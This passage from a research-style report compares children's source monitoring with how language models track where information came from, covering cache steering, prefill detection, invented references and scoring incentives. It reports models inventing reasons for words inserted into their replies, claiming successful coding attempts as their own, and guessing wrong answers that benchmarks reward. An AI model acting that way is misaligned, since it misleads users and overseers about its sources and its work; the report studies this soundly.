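It is still unclear what the trace records. When a document gives "Paris" as the answer and the model answers "Paris", a report of "context" could mean either that the document contained the answer or that the model took the answer from it. The model might have answered from its weights, so "context" was the expected report in these runs but may not have been true. When the document gives "Tokyo" and the model answers "Tokyo", the answer must have come from the document.

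The steering experiment compared supporting documents with irrelevant ones, so whether evidence was present and whether the model probably used it changed together. To separate the two, the researchers kept the false document about Tokyo and told the model either to trust it or to prefer its own knowledge. They calculated a new direction from the difference between these conditions, correcting for the effect of the instructions themselves. Applying this direction only to the answer, at α = 3, changed 31 to 100 per cent of "context" reports to "knowledge". But the model answered "Tokyo" with one set of instructions and "Paris" with the other, so the direction may partly reflect the answer's content. The document also supported only one of those answers, so the presence of evidence for the answer still changed along with its use.

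In three of the four models, when the two answers were the same, copying only the question's cached vectors changed 75 to 100 per cent of reports, while copying only the answer's vectors changed at most 3 per cent. Much of the trace therefore exists before the model starts its answer, which is consistent with a record of available evidence. However, the question's vectors include the position from which the model computes the first word of its answer, and the model may already have chosen its source there.

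The original direction also affected which source the model used. When the researchers applied it at α = 2 during the answer instead of afterwards, between 51 and 85 per cent of answers switched to the document or to memory, against the model's instructions. Random directions mostly switched fewer than 5 per cent, though they switched 24 per cent when pushing OLMo towards the document. This links the trace to the choice of source, but a signal meaning "the document contains the answer" would also make a model more likely to take the answer from there. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which the document contains the right answer and the model can be shown to have ignored it.

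### Own words or the user's

Reality monitoring, which for a model means telling its own words from the user's, needs a different kind of test. Ranjan and colleagues tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. They gave each model pairs of related words. The model had to copy the second word if it was there and think of one if it was blank. It then had to say whether the word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own).

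In the first experiment, the models judged each word immediately, and all six identified their own words correctly every time. They had little to remember, since the user's message contained a visible blank. Most also leaned towards answering "internal", which raises the score for their own words and lowers it for supplied ones. Scores for supplied words varied a lot. In the version that spread each trial over four turns, Llama 3.3 scored 100 per cent on them and the smallest Gemma model scored 47.9 per cent.

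Many errors on supplied words began with miscopying. When the smallest Gemma had to do the whole task in one reply, it wrote a different word from the one supplied on 63.2 per cent of trials. If it then called that word "internal", the answer was scored as wrong, even though the model had made the word up. It judged all 53 of the words it copied correctly to be external. In the four-turn version, it copied far better but judged only 53.5 per cent of correctly copied words to be external, so miscopying does not explain all the errors.

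The second experiment was closer to the experiments with people. A model completed 10 or 20 word pairs before the test began. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to identify where the second had come from. In half of the 4,800 runs, each new message also included feedback on whether the model's previous response was right.

| Delayed test | Own words correct | Supplied words correct |
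|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Overall | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Ranjan and colleagues say reality-monitoring theory predicts the advantage for supplied words, because memories of perceived things hold more of the detail that identifies their source. Their further analysis makes this interpretation doubtful. A model that called every word "external" would get 100 per cent of supplied words right and none of its own, without being able to tell them apart. One Gemma model came close to this, misjudging every one of its own words in 376 of 400 runs without feedback.

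To separate real discrimination from such a preference, the researchers calculated a standard measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of own words called "internal") − z(share of supplied words called "internal")

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. If a model calls its own words and supplied words "internal" equally often, d′ is zero. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception, with an average of 2.01 after ten pairs and 1.62 after twenty. The other models' better score on supplied words therefore came mostly from a preference for one answer over the other. The researchers varied the order of the two options and found no reliable effect on accuracy, so the order did not cause this preference.

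### What feedback and confidence add

Feedback removed the average difference between the two kinds of word, but it had opposite effects on some models. With ten pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28. The smallest Gemma's fell to −0.95, so it tended to call its own words external and supplied words internal. A model can be wrong this consistently only if it has some information about the source, so feedback seems to have attached the wrong answers to that information, though nobody knows why.

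Feedback also made miscopying more common, multiplying its odds by about 3.7 in the shorter runs. Longer runs increased miscopying too, but by less. Feedback adds text to the conversation, so the growing context may explain both effects. But excluding miscopied words did not bring accuracy back to the level of the immediate test. Without feedback, models answered correctly for 79.1 per cent of the supplied words they had copied properly and 67.9 per cent of those they had not.

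The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In the immediate test, they tended to give correct answers higher ratings. In the delayed test, they rated correct answers an average of 0.001 points higher than incorrect ones, and the ratings depended mainly on which model was answering. Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback on ten pairs, but tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

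The adults whom Garrison and colleagues tested also tended to credit their own words to the experimenter, but they could tell the two sources apart well, and most of the models could not. A general preference for the answer "external" is enough to produce this tendency in a model, without the expectation about effort that may explain it in people.

A more basic difference is that the word pairs stayed in the models' context during the test. For a model, the delayed test is therefore closer to searching a transcript of the session than to remembering it. A person with that transcript would find the pair, see whether the experimenter had left a blank, and get nearly every answer right, so the models' poor results are in one way more surprising than human forgetting. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default. If a long conversation exceeded it,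 the earliest pairs may have dropped out, and the model could then only guess about them.

### Words put in a model's mouth

Turn markers, which show who is speaking, can be misleading. Some systems let a user or developer write part of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Those words appear in the model's turn even though the model did not generate them.

A language model's cache does not record whether the model produced a token or somebody else inserted it. A token's keys and values depend on the weights, the token and the text before it. If somebody inserts the same word that the model would have produced, the model computes the same vectors, apart from rounding, as if it had produced the word itself. It can therefore recognise a prefill, which is text inserted into its response, only by judging whether it would have written those words. People differ because planning a word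 can leave traces in memory that hearing it does not.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested how Anthropic's Claude models make this judgement. Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude typically replied that it was an accident.

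Claude could have worked this out from the text alone, or it could have referred to activations from before the prefill that represented what it was about to say. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the trial and added a vector representing "bread" to the activations for the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding a vector for a random other word did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" vector after the prefill.

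The control with the later injection shows that the state before the reply matters, but not quite that Claude consulted an intention. The vector may have made bread seem related to the sentence, so that "bread" looked like a natural reply when Claude considered the question. Lindsey accepts a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and reading a stored intention, and he describes the abilities in his experiments as highly unreliable.

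### Later tests of the same ability

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but prefilled its reply with "Haggis is". Llama usually reported the prefill when asked. The researchers then replaced the cached vectors for the user's request with those from "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They could do this after the whole answer, just before Llama gave its verdict. Across the five subject areas they tested, the probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the other.

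They conclude that Llama compares its answer with an intention stored at the user's words. A simpler explanation is that Llama looks back at the request and checks whether the answer fits. The swap would have had the same effect in that case, because the replacement came from a request that did ask for haggis. Afendulev and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the words of the question and answer identical.

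The same study found that models also react to their own text without any question about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading the other models' replies to the same prompts. This difference partly depends on activations that represent how surprising the latest token was. But when the researchers applied only the part of the haggis swap that involved those activations, Llama's verdict stayed the same. Its stated verdict and the difference in its entropy therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms.

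In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in newer models. They took trivial preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the opposite. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and none of its genuine replies. More detailed questioning raised the figure to 95 per cent for inserted reasoning. But models asked only to continue a conversation hardly ever mentioned that somebody had replaced one of their turns.

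In about a quarter of the trials with inserted reasoning or an inserted earlier reply, Opus 4.5 claimed the text as its own but still returned to its usual preference. This loosely resembles young children who stop trusting what an informant told them when he expresses doubt, even though they cannot say that he was their source. But those children had to take account of where their belief came from, whereas a model with a stable preference may return to it without detecting the interference.

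The models' judgments about what they had written depended heavily on surface features. Claude models denied writing inserted reasoning more often after another model had rephrased it. In long transcripts of programming work, some models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.5 also mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had accidentally left in another model's messages, and its judgments changed once the researchers removed the tags.

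In Lindsey's better-known experiment, he asked models whether they noticed an injected "thought". Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, but results elsewhere have been mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that large open models can detect an injection but make up what it was about. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected 39.9 per cent of concepts injected earlier into its cache, with 0.8 per cent false alarms, but only after reading an explanation of how this could be possible. On the forum LessWrong, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce Lindsey's result, and *Introspection or entropy?* argues that injections in open models distort the answers without the models recognising anything. These disputes concern the injected thoughts, not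 the prefilled words, for which Lindsey found a different layer mattered most.

### Is there a label in the cache?

According to the source-monitoring framework, human memories mostly have no source label, but the trace that Afendulev and colleagues found looks rather like one. It determines which source the model reports even when the text is identical, and a direction calculated from capitals also works for composers.

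But their transplants cannot distinguish a label from a set of features, because copying the cache would carry over both. The experiments on imagined tastes could distinguish them, because more detailed imagining changed only the features. Steering during the answer gives some reason to doubt that the trace is a label, because the same direction helped determine which source the model used. The trace may therefore be a by-product of answering that happens to be informative afterwards. In the framework, people use traces of their own thinking as evidence in much the same way.

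Lindsey's injection experiment is closer to the experiments on imagination. The added vector represented bread and carried no information about who had written the word, yet it changed whether Claude claimed to have meant it. If Claude had relied on a label recording who wrote the word, a stronger association with bread should have made no difference. Wang and colleagues' findings on style and success also fit the idea that models judge authorship from features.

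Chat models may have something more like a label for speakers' turns. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a "self-index", a pattern in the activations for a model's own messages. When the researchers copied this pattern into a user's message, the model claimed to have written that message. Only 13 of the 25 chat models had such an index. If the index depends on whose turn the text is in, it would presumably also mark a prefilled reply as the model's own.

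Whether these judgements count as memory depends on what the model uses to make them. A model that finds a blank in the user's message is reading. The models in Afendulev and colleagues' experiments relied on what earlier processing had left behind, even after the document had changed, which is closer to remembering. But cached vectors do not fade as a child's memories do. A child questioned a week after a lesson may have forgotten the details that would identify her teacher, while a model questioned forty turns later still has every vector it stored, unless the software has truncated the conversation. Without truncation, the model's errors after a delay must come from how it searches the cache or uses what it finds.

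## Why does a model invent a source instead of saying it does not know?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, with the dates 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles and dates were wrong. The dissertation is from 2001.

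Researchers have proposed several reasons why chatbots often invent a source when they could write "I don't know". A model may treat a familiar name as a sign that it can supply the other details, its developers may have rewarded guessing, or it may have seen the reference too rarely to reproduce it. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about when a model will attach a false source to a true fact.

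### A name the model recognises

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that separates names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Google's small, open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

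They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Researchers call each direction d a feature. Its strength a is zero for most texts, and b is a constant. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. Some features in the middle layers responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, regardless of the kind of name. One unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

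These features affect whether the model answers. The chat version of the smaller Gemma refused nearly all of 100 questions when the researchers added the unknown-name feature to its activations, and far fewer when they removed the feature's direction from its weights. Adding the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The researchers had found the features in the version of Gemma without chat training, so fine-tuning seems to have connected refusals to a signal that was already there.

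A 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described how such features may work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised because the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, Claude named a sport more or less at random.

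The same mechanism can lead the model to answer when it doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and Claude declined to answer once the researchers had suppressed them enough. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper. Whether the "known answer" features activate seems to depend on whether Claude knows of the person, even when the question is about the person's papers.

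This is a plausible account of the Karpathy error, but it covers only one error in one model. Claude may also have learned some of Karpathy's papers and failed to retrieve them, as Jang and colleagues' model did with capitals. Both teams had to change the features much more than they vary naturally, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse to answer about Michael Jordan. Anthropic's researchers accept that they have found only part of the mechanism.

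Models also carry some information about whether a particular answer will be right. In another small Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that, when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, was stronger before the wrong answer about 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The model had answered all these questions, so the information was not enough to make it decline. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama-3.1-8B, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether the model will decline to answer.

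### When a wrong answer costs no more than silence

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, one model writes "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, the first model scores 60 and the second averages 64, despite giving about 36 false answers.

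Under this rule any guess pays, however unlikely it is to be right. A penalty changes that. If a wrong answer costs L points and p is the chance of being right, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L), so the penalty sets a confidence threshold. The table applies this threshold to the two models.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | A guess pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Guesser's average score | Cautious model's score |
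|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −44 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −260 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use scores from such benchmarks to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so they may end up favouring models that guess.

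*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models respond to a stated scoring rule. They added the rule to each SimpleQA question and gave the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the rule made guessing less worthwhile, so their willingness to guess depends partly on how they interpret the task. But at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

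Incentives alone cannot explain that result. A model that accurately judged its chances of being right and followed the rule would have an expected score of at least zero, because it would guess only when guessing raised that score. These models either overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule. The experiment also changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show that benchmark scores originally caused the guessing.

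The tendency to guess probably starts in pretraining, before anyone grades an answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball. A sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport, so some sport is a better prediction than an admission of ignorance. Fine-tuning has to teach the model to stop guessing, which is possible in principle. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, argues that such errors are avoidable, because a model can always abstain.

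### Too few copies of the reference

A model can only guess at details it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this for facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of items appearing only once estimates how often the next item will be new. When many items appear only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all.

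The full result is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / (number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and δ is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms remove about 2 percentage points, so the guaranteed error rate is about 18 per cent. With a million examples, it falls to about 8 per cent.

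Unlike birthdays, references follow patterns. Someone who knows the field can often guess the journal, so guessed references will be right more often than guessed birthdays, and the wrong ones will look more convincing. The result also doesn't apply to a model fine-tuned to decline, because that model is no longer calibrated in the sense the result requires.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how the quality of references depends on the size of the model and the amount written about the topic. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service compared the 8,913 results with real publications. Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for how well its details matched a real work and how relevant it was. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the curve

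quality = 1 / (1 + exp(5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀ P − 0.46 log₁₀ S))

P is the number of weights in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a large database. The curve gives these predictions:

| Works on the topic | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

By this estimate, a model with 8 billion weights does as well on a topic with a million works as a model with 70 billion does on a topic with a thousand. Model size alone explained 42 per cent of the variation in quality, and the number of works on the topic explained another 18 per cent. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The works that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion weights.

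Size does not remove the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works in the database. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic. That is far outside the range they tested, so the estimate supports little more than the conclusion that the model would have to be much larger than any yet tried.

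The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B cited the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, each with a different year. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in every topic.

The prompt probably encouraged invented references, because it required ten different references and allowed no commentary. A model that knew one book could comply only by altering that reference or making up others. A topic with more works also offers more real papers to name, which would raise the scores even if the model had learned each paper equally well. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, although the other researchers' ratings agreed with it 94.4 per cent of the time. The pattern fits what Niimi found for citation counts, so I trust the direction of both effects more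 than the exact curve.

### Recognising what it cannot produce

A model can know a fact well enough to recognise the right answer but not well enough to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they repeatedly asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. All the models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

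Commercial models show a similar gap between recalling a fact and recognising it. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, and it got half of them right. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, GPT-5.4 should therefore accept only the correct score about 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4 per cent of the time, assuming its two judgements are independent.

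A model might similarly reject its own invented reference if someone asked whether the paper existed, but Davidson and colleagues did not test references. Models also make recognition errors. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most requests to produce poorly covered facts but was less cautious when judging them. Reasoning longer before answering made little difference to how often models produced the right answer.

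### Children who think they know a word

Preschoolers also overestimate what they know when something seems familiar. In *Preexposure to objects that contrast in familiarity improves young children's lexical knowledge judgment*, Hartin, Stevenson and Merriman (2016) explain that children can judge whether they know an object's name by how familiar the object seems or by whether a name comes to mind. In earlier experiments by Marazita and Merriman, some preschoolers claimed to know names for unfamiliar objects more often if they had already seen the objects.

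The effect appeared only in children with vocabularies close to the average for a child of four years and seven months. Children with smaller vocabularies may not use familiarity at all, and those with larger ones may realise that an object can seem familiar just because they saw it recently.

Hartin and colleagues then tested whether children judge their own knowledge better after noticing the difference between familiar and unfamiliar things. In their first experiment, 94 three- and four-year-olds either matched objects to photographs or coloured and chatted. Some of those matching objects had a mix of familiar ones, such as a shoe, and unfamiliar ones, such as an egg slicer, while others had only wooden blocks. The children then said whether they knew certain words, including made-up ones such as "blicket", and whether they could name certain objects. Among children with smaller vocabularies,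 those who had handled the mixed set judged their knowledge more accurately.

A child who claims to know the name of an egg slicer and a model that wrongly attributes a paper to Karpathy seem to make the same kind of mistake. Both use familiarity with the thing in the question as evidence that they know the answer. Experiments support this in both cases, since looking at an object in advance changed the children's claims and altering the "known answer" features changed Claude's reply.

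Hartin and colleagues asked children to name any unfamiliar object they had claimed to know, and a child named it correctly or extended a familiar word to it in only four cases. A child can claim to know a name and then fail to think of one, but a language model always has a probability for every possible next token, so it can always produce some continuation. The second cue, whether an answer comes to mind, is therefore much less useful to a model unless it also takes into account how much more probable that answer is than the alternatives.

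### Pressed for an answer

Children can also invent answers if an adult insists on one. Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) showed schoolchildren and college students a short film and then asked them about it. Some questions were about events that weren't in the film, and participants had to answer even if they were guessing. A week later, some of them remembered seeing what they had made up. This was more common among the children than the college students.

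In the experiment, the invention and the source error had different causes. The participants invented details because the interviewer would not accept "I don't know". A model that must list ten references without comment is in a similar situation. The participants may not have believed their answers at that point. They made the source error a week later, when they mistook the details they had invented for something in the film.

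Patients can confabulate without any pressure to guess. Moscovitch's patient HW said he had been married for only four months, and a lack of knowledge or a reward for guessing probably doesn't explain why. Moscovitch's explanation was that HW failed to check what he had retrieved from memory. Healthy people also retrieve wrong answers, but they usually reject them before speaking.

Unlike Moscovitch's check, the mechanism that Anthropic's researchers described acts before Claude has written a title. It affects whether Claude answers but cannot check whether the title is right. A closer equivalent of Moscovitch's check would examine the reference after the model produced it. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that models often have some capacity for this. But a model may answer without running such a check, whereas HW's check was impaired. Kalai and colleagues added a simple check by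 having each model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers.

### What predicts a false source for a true fact?

This report opened with the example of a model that correctly credits reality monitoring to Johnson and Raye but gives the wrong journal and year. Thin knowledge predicts this combination well because many more pages name the authors than print the full reference, as with the papers in Niimi's study. But a model that doesn't know the journal could leave it out, so thin knowledge explains only why the model lacks the detail, not why it invents one.

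Familiarity can explain why the model answers anyway. A question about a well-known idea contains names the model recognises, and these may suppress a refusal even when the model cannot recall the journal. If so, models that are free to decline should invent the most references for moderately familiar topics, because they would recall the references for the most famous topics and decline for the most obscure. We cannot test this with Smith and colleagues' data because their prompt discouraged refusals.

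The incentive argument is less specific. It predicts guessing wherever a guess might earn a point, so it does not explain why Claude guessed for Karpathy but not for Batson. It may explain why developers have not trained models to stop guessing, especially about references, since a test that grades only the answer does not penalize a false source beside it.

The source-monitoring framework adds little to this account of how a model begins to invent a source. It describes how people judge where something that comes to mind came from, but a model can compose a reference without making any such judgement. The framework's idea of a criterion, which explains why the woman in the first section checked her heart medicine more carefully than a vitamin pill, corresponds closely to the threshold L / (1 + L), but the threshold follows from the scoring rule alone, without any theory of memory.

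The comparison is more useful for explaining what happens after the model has written the reference. The model then has to distinguish a reference it composed from one that a user or document supplied, which is a reality-monitoring problem. Most of the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested did this badly after a delay. A model may later cite its invented paper as if somebody had provided it, like the participants who remembered their own inventions as part of the film.

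The model's mistake normally ends with the conversation, while the participants still had theirs a week later. But Zhao and colleagues found that false references also reach published papers. A later model trained on those papers may learn the false references as it would real ones. A check on whether the model is recalling or inventing would then miss the error, because the model would be recalling something it had learned.

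## Can keeping track of sources be taught?

An adult can help a child keep track of a source when the child learns something or when she later has to recall it. Similarly, developers can change the training text so that a language model learns a source along with each fact, or they can give the model documents to cite when it answers. Help at recall can only use source information that was stored during learning, so its success or failure also shows how much was stored.

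### Practice before the questions

Thierry and Spence (2002), in *Source-Monitoring Training Facilitates Preschoolers' Eyewitness Memory Performance*, tested whether training could improve recall in 36 children aged three and four. The children watched "Mrs Science" do three experiments in person and three similar ones on video. Three or four days later, they watched a puppet called Billy, again both live and on video. An experimenter then asked 16 of them whether Billy had done various things "in real life or on TV", and corrected their mistakes. She also asked trick questions, such as whether they had seen Billy crown himself king on TV when he had done it in real life. The other 20 children practised on trick questions that were not about sources, such as whether Billy had crowned himself queen.

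Another experimenter then asked all the children about Mrs Science. On yes-or-no questions such as "In real life, did Mrs Science catch fish?", the trained children were right 67.6 per cent of the time. The others were right 41.4 per cent of the time, which was no better than guessing. Both groups recognised the experiments about equally well, so the training helped the children identify sources but not remember the events.

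The training came days after Mrs Science's visit, so it cannot have added anything to the children's memories of her. The trained children must have used information that the untrained children also had but ignored. Similarly, the younger children in Earhart and Roberts's study sorted photographs better when both boxes were in front of them. Just reminding children of a source may not be enough. Thierry and Spence describe an experiment by Leichtman and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds were told how they had learned about a toy and repeated it back, but did no better afterwards.

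The training did not help with questions that mixed up the two shows, such as how big the fish were that Mrs Science had picked up with her magnet. The right response was to say that this had never happened, but both groups did so only about a quarter of the time. Thierry and Spence suggest that the children did not want to contradict an adult, which seems plausible because the trained children did well on open questions that contained no false detail.

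Older children may benefit more from such training. In Poole and Lindsay's *Reducing Child Witnesses' False Reports of Misinformation from Parents* (2002), 132 children aged three to eight watched science demonstrations and later heard their parents describe events that had not happened. When an interviewer asked direct questions, practice at distinguishing what they had seen from what they had only heard about reduced false reports among seven- and eight-year-olds but not among younger children.

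The results may differ because Thierry and Spence's yes-or-no questions named a source, "in real life" or "on TV", while Poole and Lindsay's interview did not mention the alternatives. A three-year-old may be able to check a source when somebody else mentions it but not think to check it on her own. The parents' stories may also have been harder to reject than a video, so the wording of the questions is probably not the whole explanation.

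Even adults do not always benefit from training. Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, asked students which of 20 events had happened to them in childhood. A week later, they told each student that they had confirmed five of the events, but the student had actually denied one of the five, such as losing their swimming trunks at a pool. The students imagined each event and rated how well they remembered it and how firmly they believed it had happened. The next day, about half of them watched a video on the sources of memories and did three exercises with feedback. Afterwards, 25.5 per cent of the trained students and 25.2 per cent of the others accepted the false event.

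Similar instructions have worked in other experiments. In one that Bücken and colleagues describe, the instructions raised adults' accuracy about misleading details of a mock crime from about 59 to 64 per cent. The difference may be that most of the students who accepted the false event believed in it more strongly than they remembered it. Looking for sensory detail in a memory does not help much if students believe in the event because they supposedly ticked a box the week before.

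### Tying each detail to an occasion

If the link between a fact and its source is weak from the start, it makes more sense to strengthen it during learning. In Roberts, Evans and Duncanson's *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's Source Monitoring* (2016), children aged three to eight dressed up as pirates for two photography sessions two days apart. The photographer dressed as a cowgirl for one session and as a doctor for the other, and 21 details, such as the child's badge, differed between the sessions. A week after the first session, an interviewer asked the children questions such as what colour the badge was when the photographer was a cowgirl.

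In the first experiment, with 86 children, the photographer told some of them to watch carefully because each detail would be different next time. This did not make them more accurate. The older children who got this instruction gave a detail from the wrong session an average of 3.8 times out of 21, compared with 2.4 for the younger ones. Roberts and colleagues suspect that the older children remembered both badges but not which belonged to which day. The same thing happened in the matrix that stored two dates and two documents but not which date came from which document.

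In the second experiment, with 94 children, the photographer tied every detail to its session, for example by telling the child to remember wearing the flag badge "the day I was a cowgirl". These children answered an average of 10.13 questions correctly, compared with 8.29 for children who heard each detail named without the link. The benefit showed no sign of depending on age, so even three-year-olds could apparently use a link an adult had made for them.

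The evidence that tagging improved source memory in particular is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Children in the tagged group gave details from the wrong session 2.35 times on average, compared with 3.02 times for the other children, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tagged group also gave fewer details that belonged to neither session, so some of the improvement may have come from better memory for the details themselves. The interviewer's questions also repeated the photographer's phrase about the day she was a cowgirl, and tagging might help less if the questions described the session differently.

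### A grammar that marks sources

When Turkish speakers talk about the past, they have to choose a verb ending that shows how they know what happened. "Babam eve geldi" means "my father came home" and implies that the speaker saw it, while "babam eve gelmiş" implies that the speaker heard about it or worked it out, perhaps from the car in the garage. English speakers can add "I saw" or "apparently", but they don't have to. If regular practice at marking sources teaches children to keep track of them, Turkish-speaking children should be better at this than English-speaking children.

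Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues (2023) compared 50 Turkish-speaking and 50 English-speaking children, nearly all aged three or four, in *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* The children found out what was in six paper bags by looking, being told or using a clue, and then said how they knew. They earned two points for naming the source unprompted and one for choosing it from three options. The Turkish-speaking children earned 57.3 per cent of the points on average and the English-speaking children 60.8 per cent. The paper reports no statistical test of this difference, but the scores don't suggest an advantage for Turkish speakers.

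Within the Turkish group, children who more often used the ending for witnessed events when retelling a story they had watched were also better at source monitoring. The correlation was 0.34, and use of the ending still predicted their scores when the researchers controlled for vocabulary. Use of the ending for unwitnessed events showed no such relation to the scores. Kandemirci and colleagues conclude that marking sources supports source monitoring, but better source monitoring could also lead children to use the ending more, since a child has to know that she saw something before she can choose the right ending.

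The English-speaking children's results count against the stronger claim that children need this practice. Only one of them indicated having witnessed the story ("Me saw you wash the baby"), yet they named sources about as well as the Turkish-speaking children. An earlier comparison by Papafragou and colleagues likewise found no advantage for children learning Korean, whose grammar also marks sources. Kandemirci and colleagues had set out to test reports of a Turkish advantage. Those reports came from comparing Turkish children with the American children in Drummey and Newcombe's experiment, who had done the task under different conditions.

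Turkish grammar may also give too little information about sources to help much. The same ending covers hearsay and inference, so it doesn't indicate whether somebody told a child what was in the bag or she worked it out from a clue. It also doesn't identify the person who told her, which is what children have to remember when an experimenter asks who taught them a fact.

### Giving every document a name

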